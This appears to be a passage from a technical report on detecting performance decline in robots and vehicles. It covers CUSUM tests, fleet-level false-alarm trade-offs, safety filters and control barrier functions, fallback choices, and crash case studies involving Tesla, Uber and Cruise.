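Detectors that check one moment at a time are particularly weak at catching slow change. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated tests, includes a fault that builds up over 200 steps, as when a joint loses lubricant. At first the movements are almost indistinguishable from normal ones, so these detectors find nothing. They catch a sudden switch to new conditions almost perfectly.

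### Detection and false-alarm rates

The next table compares several monitors that check one attempt at a time. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested a very simple one, which raises an alarm when the gripper has hardly moved for too long. The last three rows show how Seligmann and colleagues' measure of unusual internal values performed without the measure of disagreement between plans that they normally pair it with.

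| Monitor | Robot and policy | Failures detected (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No movement (Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues) | Simulated arm, OpenVLA-OFT | 88 | 7 |
| No movement (Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues) | Simulated arm, π0.5 | 52 | 7 |
| Slow progress (Bhardwaj and colleagues) | Simulated arm, π0.5 | 64 | 5 |
| SAFE, version with memory (Bhardwaj and colleagues) | Simulated arm, π0.5 | 72 | 5 |
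| Unusual internal values (Seligmann and colleagues) | Physical arm, X-VLA, kitchen task | 100 | 7 |
| Unusual internal values (Seligmann and colleagues) | Physical arm, π0.5, drawer task | 61 | 12 |
| Unusual internal values (Seligmann and colleagues) | Physical arm, π0.5, kitchen task | 1 | 5 |

In the kitchen task, the same measure detected every failure of one policy but almost none of the other's. A company therefore has to test a monitor with the policy it will supervise.

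The simulated detection rates also overstate how well the monitors work. In the simulations by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, every failed attempt ran until the time limit, so a score that only counted elapsed steps separated failures from successes perfectly. When they compared attempts only over an early part of each task, the no-movement monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637. The slow-progress monitor had detected only 19% of failures by the halfway point.

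Monitors, like policies, lose accuracy as conditions change. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps learning after deployment. In simulation, its false-alarm rate was 8% to 9% against a target of 10%, while the rate for a version of SAFE with a fixed threshold ranged from 8% to 23%. When several conditions changed together, the new monitor's rate rose to between 19% and 37%.

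A monitor that updates its own baseline can also treat a slow decline as normal. If a forklift's failure rate rises by one percentage point a month and the monitor compares each month only with the one before, it never finds a difference of more than one point. Comparing each month with a fixed record from the day the machine entered service avoids this.

### The cumulative-sum test

To detect a slow decline, a monitor has to add up weak evidence from many tasks. A standard way to do this is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for factory inspection. For example, the owner of a forklift that normally fails 5% of its tasks might want to know if the rate rises to 10%.

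1. Give each outcome a score, the logarithm of how much more likely it is at the higher rate. A failure scores ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693. A success scores ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054.
2. Start the sum S at zero and add the score x after every task. If the result is negative, set it back to zero:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t).

3. Raise an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. After someone has dealt with the cause, start again from zero.

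Two failures in a row bring the sum to 1.386, and ten successes then lower it to about 0.85. About 13 successes cancel one failure, so the sum tends to rise only when the forklift fails more than about 7.2% of its tasks.

The floor at zero keeps a good history from hiding a new problem. Without it, 10,000 normal tasks would bring the sum down to about −167. If the forklift then began to fail 10% of the time, the sum would take about 8,000 more tasks to return to zero.

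The threshold sets the false-alarm rate. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) states the general guarantee for mobile networks, and for scores like these it reduces to

average number of tasks between false alarms ≥ e^h.

With h = 6.9, e^h is about 1,000. At a failure rate of 10%, the sum rises by an average of 0.10 × 0.693 − 0.90 × 0.054 ≈ 0.021 per task and reaches the threshold after roughly 6.9/0.021 ≈ 330 tasks.

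The guaranteed interval between false alarms is a minimum, and the actual interval is usually much longer. The table gives approximate averages for this forklift. The detection times are slightly shorter than simple division would give, because the floor at zero raises the sum slightly.

| Threshold | Guaranteed tasks between false alarms | Actual average | Tasks to detect a rise to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
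| 3 | 20 | 1,300 | 110 |
| 5 | 150 | 11,000 | 210 |
| 6.9 | 1,000 | 76,000 | 300 |

An owner who can accept one false alarm every 1,300 tasks could use a threshold of 3 and detect the change almost three times as fast.

These averages are accurate only if the assumed normal failure rate is correct. If the forklift's true normal rate is 6% instead of 5%, false alarms at a threshold of 6.9 become about ten times as frequent. Even 475 observed tasks give an estimate of the rate only to within about one percentage point. Failures also have to be independent, but a single rainy day can cause a cluster of them.

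### What happens before the alarm

During those 330 tasks, the forklift fails about 33 times, about 17 more than normal. At 100 tasks a day, those tasks take a little over three days. The delay varies widely by chance, and 150 or 500 tasks would not be unusual. A larger change triggers the alarm sooner, after about 70 tasks if the failure rate jumps to 20%.

Whether 17 extra failures are acceptable depends on how serious each failure is. If the forks miss a pallet and the forklift tries again, the owner loses a few minutes. If the forklift drops a load near a worker, even one failure is too many, and the owner needs a safeguard that acts immediately.

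Monitoring small errors gives an earlier warning than monitoring failed jobs, because a robot can retry a failed grasp and still finish the job. If an arm that does 100 jobs a day, with up to three tries per job, starts to fail 10% of its tries instead of 5%, it still fails only about one job every ten days. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart of first-try failures would detect the change in about three days.

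### One machine or the whole fleet

Pooling data from many machines speeds up detection when they all change together. For example, suppose 200 forklifts work around the clock and together do 20,000 tasks a day. If a faulty update doubles their failure rate, and detecting the change takes 330 tasks, the fleet will complete those tasks in less than half an hour.

The same pooled test hides a single bad machine, as a fleet's average success rate does. Even if one forklift failed every task, the fleet's failure rate would rise only from 5% to about 5.5%, well below the 7.2% at which the sum begins to climb.

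Each machine therefore needs its own test as well, but 200 tests produce 200 times as many false alarms as one. With a threshold of 6.9, the fleet would have a false alarm about every four days. With a threshold of 3, it would have about 15 a day, enough for staff to start ignoring them. In experiments on census data about adults' incomes in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), a stricter limit for each test reduced false alarms but often made detection less sensitive. Raising each forklift's threshold by ln 200 ≈ 5.3 would keep the fleet's false alarms as rare as a single machine's, but would add about 250 tasks to the detection time.

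Splitting the data by condition has the same drawback. A separate sum for tasks at dusk would reveal a weakness that good daylight results conceal. But if the forklift does only ten tasks a day at dusk, accumulating 330 of them takes about a month.

### Missed faults and false alarms

Lowering a threshold catches more faults and causes more false alarms, so the right setting depends on the harm each error does. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues worked this out for a simulated arm that stops and starts again after every alarm. In simplified form, the highest false-alarm rate at which the monitor is still worth having is

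f* = p/(1 − p) × d × s/k,

where p is the share of attempts that fail, d the share of failures detected, s the saving from a correct alarm and k the loss from a false one.

With a restart counted as 1 and the time for a typical successful attempt as 0.1, a correct alarm saved only 0.09, because the failing attempt had already used much of its time. A false alarm lost about 1.24, because it threw away a good attempt. With 13.7% of attempts failing and 87.9% of failures detected, the break-even false-alarm rate, f*, was 1.01%. The actual rate was 7.25%, so the arm would have done better without the monitor.

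That result assumes that failures do no damage, as in a simulation where the arm merely runs out of time. If each correct alarm also prevented damage equivalent to one restart, s would be 1.09 and f* about 12%, and the same monitor would be worth having.

The actual false-alarm rate can also be far from the planned one. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set the threshold of a detector modelled on SAFE for a 5% false-alarm rate. On tasks the detector had not been trained on, the rate averaged 26.5%.

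### Tesla's unexpected braking

Phantom braking, in which a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, is the same kind of error as a monitor's false alarm. In February 2022 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into phantom braking in 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. It closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action (NHTSA, *Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2026).

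NHTSA had received 1,182 complaints from owners, and Tesla had received 25,731. Typically, a car at motorway speed slowed by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds, with nothing ahead in its lane. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and NHTSA found no crashes or injuries. It closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said this was not a finding that the cars had no defect.

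Some of the braking in Tesla's data coincided with its switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. Tesla released two updates to address the problem in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates may explain much of the fall, but drivers may also have become used to the braking and stopped reporting it.

Complaint counts are a poor signal for a monitor because publicity can raise them. Owners' complaints rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by mid-February 2022, and NHTSA notes that they coincided with a recall, the opening of the inquiry and news coverage. A CUSUM of complaints could have raised an alarm because of the news coverage. Counts of braking events from the cars, divided by the distance driven, would not depend on publicity.

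The agency's open investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings concerns the opposite error. In those crashes, the cars gave an alert only just before impact or not at all. A change that stops a car from braking for shadows could also make it slower to brake for a real vehicle in poor light. The closing document gives no figures on missed obstacles, so the fall in complaints alone does not show that the updates improved safety overall.

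### What makes an alert useful

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that each monitored condition specify the assumption being checked, the signal and how often it arrives, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and the person or system responsible. The alert "Camera performance degraded" includes almost none of this. A better alert for the forklift would be "Marker test 1 cm off on truck 12. Recalibrate the camera before Friday. Maintenance team to confirm."

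The deadline for a repair should depend on the rate of decline. In the loose-mount example, an alert at 1 centimetre leaves about two months before the error reaches 2 centimetres and the success rate drops to 97.7%, so a mechanic can fit the repair into a normal schedule. An alert at 4 centimetres, when a quarter of jobs are failing, would mean taking the forklift out of service at once.

The response also needs to be tested separately, because one that seems sensible can do harm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had a simulated arm pause, release any object it held, and back away before trying again. In one set of 66 failed attempts, the arm could probably still have rescued 14 at some point without this response and 33 with it. With a policy they had deliberately weakened, the response lowered the number from 51 to 41 out of 87.

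An owner can test the whole chain by creating a small fault, for instance by turning a camera one degree while the forklift is out of service. The owner should record whether the alert appears, how long it takes, and whether the right person acts on it. The test should also cover failures of the monitor itself, such as outdated data or a lost connection. A monitor that stops working should also trigger an alert, because people could otherwise take the lack of alerts to mean that the forklift is working properly.

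### Logs, scheduled checks and updates

A log has to include successes as well as failures, or nobody can calculate a failure rate. For each task, a robotic forklift should record the outcome, the number of tries, the motor current, the light level, and the start and end times of any human takeover. It should also record its software and sensor calibration versions. Without them, an engineer who finds that failures doubled in March can't tell whether the cause was an update, a new camera or a change of season.

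Scheduled checks cover faults that normal work doesn't expose, such as a worn emergency brake that the forklift rarely uses. If a fault can begin at any time, a weekly check finds it an average of three and a half days after it starts, and a monthly check about two weeks after.

After an update, earlier test results can't be assumed to apply, and a short test may miss a serious decline. Suppose the owner runs 100 test tasks and accepts the new version if it fails no more than seven. A version that fails 10% of tasks, twice the normal rate, would still pass 21% of the time, and an unchanged version would be rejected 13% of the time. With 400 tasks and a limit of 28 failures, both error rates fall to about 3%.

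Running the old and new versions on the same recorded scenes is faster and removes differences in the weather, but a recording can't show how the forklift's new movements would have changed the scene. The owner can then install the update on ten forklifts before updating the other 190. The ten do 1,000 tasks a day between them, so a CUSUM of their pooled results would detect a doubled failure rate in about eight hours of round-the-clock work.

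## Independent limits on movement and safe ways to stop

A cumulative-sum test may need hundreds of tasks to detect that a forklift is failing more often, but a forklift about to hit somebody has to brake within a fraction of a second. Engineers therefore put a separate layer between the model and the motors to check every command before the machine carries it out, regardless of the model's confidence.

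In Or's terms, this is runtime action authorization. The layer can let a proposed movement through, change it, block it, replace it with a fallback, or refer it to a person. The movement goes ahead unchanged only if it passes every check on the request itself, the reliability and age of the data behind it, the machine's physical limits and the site's rules. The layer also needs a fallback ready and a log that lets investigators reconstruct the decision. Or's proposal is a way to compare systems, not finished software.

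### From hard limits to backup controllers

The simplest protection is a hard limit on one quantity, such as speed, gripping force or the area in which the machine may move. A cap on motor speed works even if every camera is covered in mud. But a cap low enough to make a forklift safe in a crowded aisle also slows it in an empty one.

A collision check uses more information. It works out the space the machine will sweep through in the next second or so, and rejects the command if that space overlaps an obstacle on the map. The machine then needs another command from somewhere. A safety filter supplies one by choosing the permitted command nearest to the proposed one:

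ã = the permitted a that minimises ‖a − a_proposed‖.

If the planner commands 1.0 metre per second forwards and 0.2 to the left, but the forward limit is 0.6, the filter outputs 0.6 forwards and 0.2 to the left. The robot then moves at 18° to its heading instead of 11°, so even the numerically nearest permitted command can change the task. A filter can also leave a robot stuck if the planner keeps commanding it to drive through a pallet and the filter reduces the speed to zero each time.

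Filters need rules in numerical form. A filter can keep a gripper 10 centimetres from a person's face, but it can't enforce "never microwave the metal bowl", which doesn't specify a distance. It also can't replace interface checks, because a command in the wrong units may still fall within the limits.

The last protection is a switch to a backup controller simple enough for engineers to verify in full. A forklift's backup controller might only brake in a straight line. The switch has to happen while the backup can still succeed. If a forklift needs 0.75 metres to stop and covers 0.12 metres between checks, the backup must take over before the gap to an obstacle falls below 0.87 metres. Switching abandons the task, whereas a filter lets the robot continue with a modified movement.

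### Control barrier functions

Many safety filters use a control barrier function to decide which commands to permit. This is a formula h(s) that gives the safety margin in the machine's current state s. It is positive when the machine is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. A command a is permitted if

ḣ(s, a) + α(h(s)) ≥ 0,

where ḣ is the rate at which the margin would change under that command. The function α is zero when the margin is zero and grows with it. A common choice is α(h) = γh, with γ a positive constant. The margin may then shrink quickly while it is large, must shrink more slowly as it runs out, and may not shrink at all once it reaches zero. A machine that starts with a positive margin and always obeys the condition never crosses the boundary.

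The distance to an obstacle is a poor choice of h for a machine that can't stop instantly. A robot 10 centimetres from a wall at 2 metres a second has not hit it yet but certainly will. A better margin subtracts the braking distance:

h = d − v²/(2b),

where d is the gap, v the speed and b the braking deceleration. For a robot moving at 1.2 metres a second with a gap of 0.8 metres and b = 1.6 metres per second squared, h = 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35 metres. If the robot accelerates at u, this margin changes at the rate −v − vu/b, so the condition becomes

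u ≤ b(γh/v − 1).

With γ = 1, the limit is −1.13, so the robot must brake at 1.13 metres per second squared or more. With γ = 5, the limit is +0.73, so the robot may still speed up. Both settings require full braking when h reaches zero. A small γ makes the robot slow down early and gently, which takes longer. A large γ leaves less margin for anything the formula omits, such as delay or a person walking towards the robot.

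### When the filter receives the wrong distance

Take the same robot with 0.8 metres clear ahead, and ignore any extra safety margin. With no delay, the highest speed from which it can stop in time is

v = √(2 × 1.6 × 0.8) = 1.6 metres a second.

With a delay of 0.25 seconds before the brakes act, the limit falls to 1.25 metres a second. If the map is wrong and the true gap is 0.5 metres, the safe speed is 0.93 metres a second, but the filter still permits 1.25 because it uses the mapped gap of 0.8 metres. At that speed, the robot covers 0.31 metres before it starts to brake and hits the obstacle at about 0.98 metres a second.

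The filter's arithmetic was correct, but it used a map that contained an error. Such an error can pass several checks in a row. In Or's example, an outdated map omits a pallet, so the planner proposes a short cut through the aisle. The instruction passes its check because "move to the target pallet" is harmless. The motor controller accepts the speed because it treats the map as valid. None of these checks tests whether the evidence about the aisle is good enough to justify moving at all.

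If the software estimates that the gap is between 0.5 and 0.8 metres, it can use 0.5 in its calculation and slow to 0.93 metres per second. That doesn't help when the estimate is wrong and the stated uncertainty is small. A second sensor wired directly to the brakes, such as a short-range laser scanner, protects against more of these errors because it doesn't use the map.

### What a safety layer costs

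A filter that always outputs zero movement would prevent every collision the robot could cause, but the robot would complete no tasks. A fair test therefore has to report the harm avoided together with the tasks lost and the delay added.

Ordinary success rates make the first two hard to separate because, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out, they count a task completed through unsafe behaviour as a success. Suppose a learned policy completes 900 of 1,000 deliveries but hits something during 30 of them. With a filter, it completes 870 and hits something during four. The success rate falls by 3 percentage points, but completed deliveries without a collision fall only from 870 to 866, while those with one fall from 30 to 4.

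The added delay also lowers the robot's highest safe speed. If the filter takes 50 milliseconds to run, the robot with 0.8 metres clear has a total delay of 0.3 seconds, and its highest safe speed drops from 1.25 to 1.19 metres a second. Running the check alongside the model instead of after it can avoid some of this delay, but the machine must not move until both have finished.

### Tempe, March 2018

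On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The Volvo was running Uber's experimental driving software, with a human operator in the driver's seat. According to the crash report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

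| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been. Without that record, it could not extrapolate her sideways movement, so it predicted that she would either stand still or travel along the next lane. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible.

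The car should then have braked hard, but Uber's software suppressed braking for one second in emergencies so that it could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, it was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer do so, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

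Even without the pause, braking at the software's maximum of 7 metres per second squared, starting 1.2 seconds before the crash, would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph (63 km/h) to roughly 18 mph, ignoring brake lag. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone. The operator looked down from 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It attributed the distraction to automation complacency and criticised Uber for removing the second operator from its test cars.

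The car came with the missing check, Volvo's own emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no rule for prioritizing commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and did not measure unnecessary braking, so it overstates the benefit, though probably not by enough to change the conclusion.

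After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's automatic braking active, kept an object's tracking history when the software reclassified it, and allowed the car to brake hard to lessen an impact it could no longer prevent.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, using the technical investigation that Cruise commissioned.

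About 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit the woman, its software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But the software did not account for collisions between other road users, so the taxi did not slow down. The software stopped tracking her reliably 2 seconds before impact. She entered the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, and braking at that moment would have avoided contact. The taxi sent its braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h).

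The taxi did have one protection that the Uber software lacked. It braked because something occupied the space ahead, even though it could no longer classify her consistently. She was then low and close to the bumper, where the taxi's body blocked much of the lidar's view, and the software recorded a collision from the side. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose its response by the type of collision, and it pulled over after a side impact of this kind. The more serious failure came when the taxi started moving again, about a twentieth of a second after it had stopped, and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

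A wheel was spinning against the trapped woman's body, and the software eventually stopped the taxi because it was not moving as commanded. Koopman reports that the pull-over could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. A crude comparison between commanded and actual movement limited the harm. The software never identified a trapped person, although her legs were visible to a side camera throughout.

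The software set no condition for moving again. It had recently tracked a pedestrian, lost her, and then registered a collision. Koopman argues that the taxi should have stayed still until remote staff had at least authorised the movement. Staff connected within 5 seconds, but the taxi was already pulling over by then.

Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It recalled 950 units of the software and said the update would have kept the taxi stationary. By then, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended Cruise's permit, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. According to the investigation report Cruise (2024) filed with the state, staff had played or tried to play the full video for regulators, sometimes over a poor connection, but had not pointed out the second movement.

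The technical investigation of the Cruise crash found no hardware or software fault, and Uber's software logged no sensor or system failure on the trip that ended in its crash. A monitor that checked only for faults would therefore have detected nothing in either car.

### When a stopped vehicle is the hazard

A driverless car that can't continue its trip should reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that in the SAE J3016 standard, the term means only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, and that this state need not be the least risky option available.

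Two crashes in October 2025 show how dangerous a stationary car can be. Each killed the driver of a Tesla Model 3 that was stopped on a freeway. On 6 October, a semitrailer hit one in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida, according to WKMG ClickOrlando's *Fatal crash shuts down I-4 in Seminole County* (2025). On 31 October, a pickup hit the other in Mesa, Arizona, at about 3 am.

Tesla's filings to the US road-safety regulator list a driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as 0 mph in each case. The link between the filings and the news reports is an inference, though a strong one for the Florida crash, because Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* matched the city, month, car model and time. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) made a similar match for Mesa.

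Nobody outside Tesla can tell from these filings why the cars stopped. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla redacted the description of events, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. Electrek suggests that phantom braking or a medical emergency could explain the Florida crash, but the public record doesn't favour either, and the system being engaged doesn't prove that it caused the stop.

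The danger to a stationary car is clearer. Suppose a truck approaches at 105 km/h, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The truck needs about 128 metres to avoid a stationary car, but only 48 metres to avoid one still moving at 48 km/h. Automation in the approaching vehicle may not prevent a crash. The NTSB describes a crash on Interstate 95 in which a Ford in hands-free mode hit a stationary Hyundai at 72.4 mph (117 km/h), and two people died. According to the records, neither the driver nor the system braked or steered before impact.

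### Choosing a fallback

Stopping in place can be the wrong response for a robot too. An arm that has trapped somebody's hand should release it. The right fallback depends on what the machine is doing and which parts still work.

| Fallback | Where it works well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing | Evidence is weak but the sensors still work | Faster traffic may come up from behind |
| Stopping in place | Quiet aisles; after hitting something unidentified | Fast traffic; robots that are balancing or pressing on a person |
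| Pulling over | A clear shoulder and reliable sensors | Needs the perception that may have failed |
| Handing over | An attentive person with several seconds to spare | The person may be distracted or lack information |
| Continuing with reduced function | One failed part and a short route to safety | A second fault may leave no protection |

Slowing is usually the best first response, because it gains time and leaves the other options open. Handing control to a person works least well in an emergency. In the Tempe crash, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for even an attentive operator to prevent the collision. A handover works better at foreseeable limits, such as the end of a mapped area, because the software can warn the driver well in advance.

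Continuing with reduced function can be safer than stopping, even if moving is riskier per minute. Suppose a faulty car stopped in a motorway lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance per minute of being hit, and help takes 20 minutes to arrive, for a total risk of about 2%. Driving slowly to the next exit would take 3 minutes at a risk of 1 in 500 per minute, for a total of about 0.6%. If the collisions are equally severe, continuing is safer unless its risk exceeds about 1 in 150 per minute. A stationary car can also endanger people who never come near it, as when Waymo's cars blocked firefighters during the San Francisco blackout.

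A forklift needs tighter rules because a temporary workaround easily becomes routine. If its upper camera fails, it might still be allowed to carry pallets at floor level and half speed until the shift ends, but not to stack them on high shelves. The software should enforce both these limits and the end-of-shift deadline.

The conditions for restarting need as much care as the decision to stop. If dust triggered the stop, the forklift can clean its lens, measure a known marker and resume by itself. If it has touched something it can't identify, it should stay still until a person has looked underneath.
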